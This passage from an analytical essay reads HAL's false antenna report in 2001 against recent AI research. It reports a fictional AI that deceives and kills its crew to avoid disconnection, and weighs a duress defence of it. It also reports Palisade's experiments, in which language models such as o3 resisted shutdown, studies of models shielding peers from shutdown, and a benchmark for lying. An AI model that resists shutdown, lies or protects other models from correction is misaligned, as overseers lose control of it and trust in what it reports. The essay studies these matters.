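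Mental Floss, like Filmsite, takes the misnamed move as an early warning and finds it almost inconceivable that Kubrick would have missed the mistake. Clay Waldrop, quoted in the *HAL 9000 Playing Chess in 2001* thread, similarly argues that Kubrick had played too much chess to get the notation wrong. Kubrick cared about the game. Gelmis mentions his days as a young chess hustler in Greenwich Village, and the film has a Russian scientist named Smyslov, like the former world champion.

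If the chess slip is a malfunction, it counts against the idea that HAL reported the fault to escape an awkward conversation, because he was already making mistakes before that conversation. But it is a different kind of mistake, since HAL finds the winning move and misnames its square, whereas he is wrong about the condition of the AE-35 unit itself.

The Chess.com article also describes an interpretation in which HAL hasn't failed and learns something from Poole's response. One could also argue that HAL misstates the move on purpose, to see whether Poole will check what he is told. Poole doesn't, which would encourage HAL if he were planning to lie about the antenna. But nothing later in the film depends on the result. HAL reports the fault to Bowman, who asks for a printed copy and takes it to Mission Control.

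The novelist and chess writer Tim Krabbé is less impressed with Kubrick's chess. In *Willi Schlage*, Krabbé (1999) calls the 1910 game plain and suggests that a player impressed by its queen sacrifice might be weak enough to get the notation wrong. The slip is easy to make, since anyone looking at the board from Poole's side would call the square "bishop three". Kubrick had a chance to correct it when he had Douglas Rain redub Martin Balsam's recording of HAL's voice, but an error in the script could have survived the change of actor.

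A slip by the film-makers seems the most likely explanation, but only slightly. HAL names no other numbered square in the scene, so we can't check whether he usually gets the numbering right. The chess game is therefore weak evidence in an argument about the antenna.

### Comparing the three readings

The error reading explains why HAL offers to test the unit, but it has to treat the timing of his report as a coincidence. The diversion motive explains the timing but not the offer. The conflicting-orders reading can explain both if HAL believes his own report. On this reading, talking about the secret brings on the false alarm, and he offers to test the unit because he thinks the fault is real. This requires the extra assumption that keeping a secret can make a computer misjudge an antenna part. Clarke's first novel supplies this assumption, but in the film only the timing and Floyd's recording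 suggest it.

In the table, the last three details fit all three readings and so can't help a viewer choose between them.

| Detail in the film | Error reading | Lie reading | Conflicting-orders reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL reports the fault just after discussing the mission's secrecy | Coincidence | Explained if he wanted to change the subject | Explained |
| HAL proposes refitting the unit | Explained | Explained if he planned to fake a failure or get someone outside | Explained if he believed his report |
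| HAL leaves Bowman unharmed on the first spacewalk | Explained | Explained unless he wanted the crew outside to kill them | Explained |
| HAL kills Poole before the test | Explained if he had begun to doubt himself | Hard to explain if he could fake the failure | Partly explained, since killing the crew ends the need to deceive them |
| The bench test finds no fault and the twin 9000 disagrees with HAL | Fits | Fits | Fits |
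| HAL blames human error | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| HAL misnames a chess move | Fits | Fits | Fits |

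## How the scene is used to discuss AI mistakes and shutdown

Before they act on HAL's report, Bowman and Poole need to judge how likely it is to be wrong, but they don't need to know why. HAL's perfect record makes that judgment harder.

### Checking a computer that has never been wrong

A record of no mistakes depends partly on how hard anyone has looked for them. Murray Campbell, who helped build IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, discusses HAL's mistake in the chess game against Poole in a chapter in *HAL Origins*, an online compilation of writing about HAL. Campbell suggests that Poole misses the mistake because it has never occurred to him that HAL could make one. Nobody records it, and HAL can keep saying that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake.

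Ravishankar Iyer, an engineer at the University of Illinois, wrote the chapter on reliable computing in Stork's *HAL's Legacy* (1998 edition). Its title, "Foolproof and incapable of error?", turns HAL's boast into a question. In his overview of the book, Stork says Iyer shows how engineers could make the hardware of a computer like HAL reliable enough for a long space mission. The methods for software are less effective. *Open the Pod Bay Doors, HAL* (2001), an article about the book in the magazine Dr. Dobb's, calls reliable software the "Achilles' heel" of dependable computing.

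The usual way to catch a computer's errors is to run the same calculation on another one. *Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Iyer, Patel and colleagues, 1991) describes a common arrangement in which two identical machines work in parallel and a third component compares their results. A difference means that something has gone wrong, but it doesn't show which machine is wrong, according to *N-Modular Redundancy*, a set of Florida State University course notes. With three machines, the one that disagrees is probably at fault, so the system can accept the majority's answer and keep running. NASA's Space Shuttle took a majority vote among four computers.

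The film has HAL and one twin 9000, which is a tie. In Clarke's novel, with two 9000s on Earth, HAL loses the vote.

A vote is only useful if the machines fail for different reasons. Hardware can wear out or be damaged by its surroundings, but software faults typically come from the design or its implementation, according to Iyer and colleagues. Two copies of a program contain the same design faults, so given the same data, they will usually make the same mistake, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it.

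HAL and the twin disagree, so a design fault that affects both equally probably isn't the cause. One of them may have a damaged component, or they may have received different data, which is roughly what HAL implies when he blames human error. Their experiences also differ, since HAL has spent weeks keeping a secret from two men he talks to every day, while the twin, as far as the film shows, has nobody to deceive. The disagreement is therefore what the conflicting-orders reading would predict, although a bad circuit would produce it too.

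Asking HAL to repeat his forecast would have told the crew much less. Iyer and colleagues explain that rerunning a calculation on the same machine can catch a passing glitch but not a permanent fault.

### How much the evidence should count

This example uses invented numbers to estimate how much the bench test and the twin's finding should lower the crew's confidence in HAL. In this example, HAL's fault reports are right 99.9 per cent of the time. The bench test passes 5 per cent of units that are about to fail and 99 per cent of sound ones. The twin disagrees with HAL in 1 per cent of the cases where he is right and 90 per cent of the cases where he is wrong.

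The table follows 100,000 such reports through the checks. The last row adds a second computer on Earth, as in the novel, with errors assumed to be independent of the first computer's.

| Evidence so far | HAL right | HAL wrong | Chance that HAL is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL's report alone | 99,900 | 100 | 99.9% |
| The unit passes the bench test | 4,995 | 99 | 98% |
| The twin disagrees with HAL | 50 | 89 | 36% |
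| A second twin disagrees with HAL | 0.5 | 80 | Under 1% |

Multiplying odds gives the same result. The odds start at 999 to 1 in HAL's favour. The bench test multiplies them by 0.05/0.99 and the twin by 0.01/0.90, which leaves odds of about 0.56 to 1, or a probability of 36 per cent.

With these numbers, Bowman and Poole should still trust HAL when they find nothing wrong with the unit. HAL so rarely reports a sound unit as faulty that most of the units he reports that pass the bench test are faulty ones the test has missed. The twin's finding lowers the chance that HAL is right to 36 per cent, but that is still too high to ignore, and the crew were sensible to want another test.

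The figure for the bench test is the least certain, because HAL has said that the unit will work normally until it fails. If the bench test passes half of all failing units instead of 5 per cent, the chance that HAL is right is still 85 per cent after the twin disagrees. The last row is also uncertain, because the second computer on Earth may run the same program on the same data as the first. If it does, the two will nearly always agree, and the second result adds almost no evidence.

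The calculation also treats HAL as an instrument that is sometimes inaccurate. If he might be lying, thousands of correct predictions made when he had nothing to hide are poor evidence about one he makes while keeping a secret. The refit test has the same weakness, since HAL could fake a failure by moving the dish.

### Is disconnection murder?

How sure the astronauts should be before disconnecting HAL depends partly on what disconnection would do to him. Dennett argues that Bowman commits assault but not murder, because he removes the memory modules without smashing them. This leaves HAL in something like a coma, against his will and for an indefinite time. In Clarke's sequel, HAL's creator revives him.

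Dennett then imagines defending HAL in court. One defence is duress, which can excuse a person who kills to save their own life. HAL may not have understood that disconnection was reversible, and Dennett thinks his trainers might be partly to blame for that. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without him. Dennett asks what a person would do if they thought the mission they had devoted their life to mattered more than anything else.

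Duress is a reasonable defence for a machine that expects to die, but it is a weak defence for killing the three hibernating crew members, who had threatened nobody and didn't know about the plan to disconnect HAL. Even Bowman and Poole meant to disconnect him only if his prediction that the AE-35 unit would fail proved wrong. Duress also can't excuse the false fault report, because HAL made it before anyone discussed disconnecting him.

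Dennett also considers whether HAL was too disturbed to be responsible. We excuse people who can no longer respond to reasons and new evidence, and Dennett says the only sign of such a condition in HAL is that he has made a mistake. HAL's lawyer could therefore use the AE-35 report as evidence of a malfunction if it was an honest error, but a calculated lie would suggest that HAL's mind was working properly. The lawyer would also have trouble combining this defence with duress, which depends on HAL having acted rationally.

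### HAL without the antenna

Journalists who use HAL as a warning sometimes leave out the AE-35 fault report. The Dr. Dobb's article says that HAL kills the astronauts because he believes they are endangering the mission, and it quotes the argument at the pod bay doors at length, but it never mentions the AE-35 unit. The Register's article on *2001* presents HAL as the source of fifty years of anxiety about "rogue AIs" and also omits his prediction that the unit would fail.

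Garfinkel's Wired feature *Happy Birthday, HAL* (1997) includes the fault report and the search that found no fault. He then says the astronauts blame HAL and decide to shut him off, but leaves out the twin 9000 and the test they had agreed to run. With some irony, Garfinkel takes HAL's side and calls the plan "treachery".

The AE-35 unit plays a larger part in an essay by Tim Ventura, which *HAL Origins* also reproduces. He calls HAL one of science fiction's "great early alignment failures", where alignment means making AI systems do what people intend. He sees the AE-35 report as the point where HAL's contradictory orders break the mission, and says the lip-reading turns "the alignment problem" into "a shutdown problem". His order of events is sensible, but he takes the explanation that contradictory orders caused HAL's failure from Clarke's sequel and treats it as settled.

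A retelling that starts with the killings presents HAL as a machine that murders people to avoid being shut down. It leaves out the evidence that something was wrong with him, the test that could have cleared him, and the possibility that his trouble began with his instructions. The role of instructions is one of the main issues in recent experiments on shutdown.

### Palisade's experiments and the argument over instructions

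In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether language models would let someone switch them off. It gave each model a series of simple tasks and warned it partway through that its computer was about to shut down. In some versions, the instructions also told the model to allow the shutdown. In the early tests, OpenAI's o3 prevented the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction and in 7 of 100 with it.

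Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the experiment in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). They read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote before it acted, and found that the model treated finishing the tasks as its main goal. The instructions were to complete the tasks and to allow the shutdown, but did not make clear which took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, stopped resisting.

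Palisade answered with further experiments, which Futurism's *Go Out Swinging* describes as a follow-up to the work on o3. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* lists Gemini 2.5, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 among the models that resisted. According to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*, the wording this time was strong and "unambiguous". Some models still interfered, in one condition 97 per cent of the time. Palisade concluded that ambiguity couldn't be the whole explanation but admitted, according to The Week, that "we don't have robust explanations" for why models sometimes resist.

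Two other results from Palisade don't fit the ambiguity account well. Models resisted shutdown more often when the prompt suggested that they would never run again, which shouldn't matter to a system that is only confused about its priorities. They were also less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, which contains a developer's standing instructions and normally outranks a user's request. Putting it there should have made it clearer which instruction took priority.

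Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result still holds for the models they tested, since one added sentence was enough to stop the behaviour. What those models did can be explained without a preference for staying on, though they may have had a weak one that a firm order could override. The case for a survival drive rests mainly on the models that kept resisting after the wording was clear, and even their resistance could plausibly come from a strong habit of finishing tasks.

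The argument resembles the one over HAL's fault report. In both cases, people agree on what the machine did but disagree about whether a motive, a malfunction or conflicting instructions caused it. The comparison doesn't extend to the killings, because HAL gives his motive for those when he tells Bowman that he can't allow the men to disconnect him.

Unlike Palisade's shutdown experiments, HAL's scene can't be rerun to test an explanation. Palisade could change a sentence in the instructions and repeat the experiment hundreds of times, while HAL makes one report in one set of circumstances. Palisade also told the models to accept shutdown. Bowman and Poole never give HAL that order or a chance to agree to their plan to disconnect him, because they try to keep it from him.

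In a later study reported by Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found AI models acting to protect one another from shutdown, which the researchers call "peer preservation". The models did this more often when they knew other models were present. The researchers suggest that the models may have picked up the pattern from human data, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The twin 9000 does the opposite when it exposes HAL's error. But if a checking computer might protect the one it checks, its agreement is weaker evidence, even if the two share no design fault.

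### Testing for a lie

Telling a lie from a mistake requires evidence of what the speaker believes. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues looked for this evidence in language models by asking for a fact in a neutral setting and then asking again under pressure to say something else. They define a model as lying if it contradicts its neutral answer, and as mistaken if it gives the same false answer both times.

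Mission Control had the ship's telemetry, so it could have tried something similar with HAL by sending the antenna readings back to him labelled as data from another spacecraft and asking whether the unit would fail. If HAL predicted a failure again, he probably believed what he had told Bowman, but if he called the unit sound, that would be strong evidence that he had lied.

HAL might recognise the disguised data. The test would also be unreliable for the HAL of Clarke's first Odyssey novel, who hides his wish to break the link with Earth even from himself. He might read the data correctly because nothing depended on it, and then look like a deliberate liar.

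### Keeping a secret without lying

The order that Clarke blames for HAL's breakdown is now fairly ordinary for an AI system. A company that builds a product on a language model may tell the model to keep its instructions confidential. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, tells a model to refuse when a user probes for confidential material and to neither confirm nor deny what it contains, but also not to lie. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, similarly says that Claude may decline to reveal its instructions but shouldn't claim to have none.

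The 1965 draft is a good test of a rule that lets a computer stay silent but not lie, because Poole asks HAL directly whether the mission has only its official purpose. HAL could have avoided lying by saying he wasn't able to discuss it, but that would have told Poole there was something to discuss, especially as HAL had just confirmed a string of harmless statements. To give nothing away, he would have had to refuse to answer the whole set of questions. The planners wanted a crew that didn't suspect a secret, and a computer following this rule can't guarantee that.

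Nobody in the film asks HAL about the secret, so he could have kept it by not bringing it up. Instead he raises the Moon rumours with Bowman as though they puzzled him too. Even if everything he said were literally true, he would be giving Bowman a false impression, which both companies' documents treat as a form of deception.

Such a rule would have made no difference to the antenna report if HAL simply misjudged the unit. If conflicting orders caused the report, the rule might have helped, but only if HAL's designers had built it in from the start. In Clarke's sequel, HAL's basic purpose rules out concealment, so even silence would violate it unless the designers had allowed him to keep some things to himself. With that permission, when Bowman asked what he meant about second thoughts, HAL could have said that he wasn't free to discuss parts of the mission.
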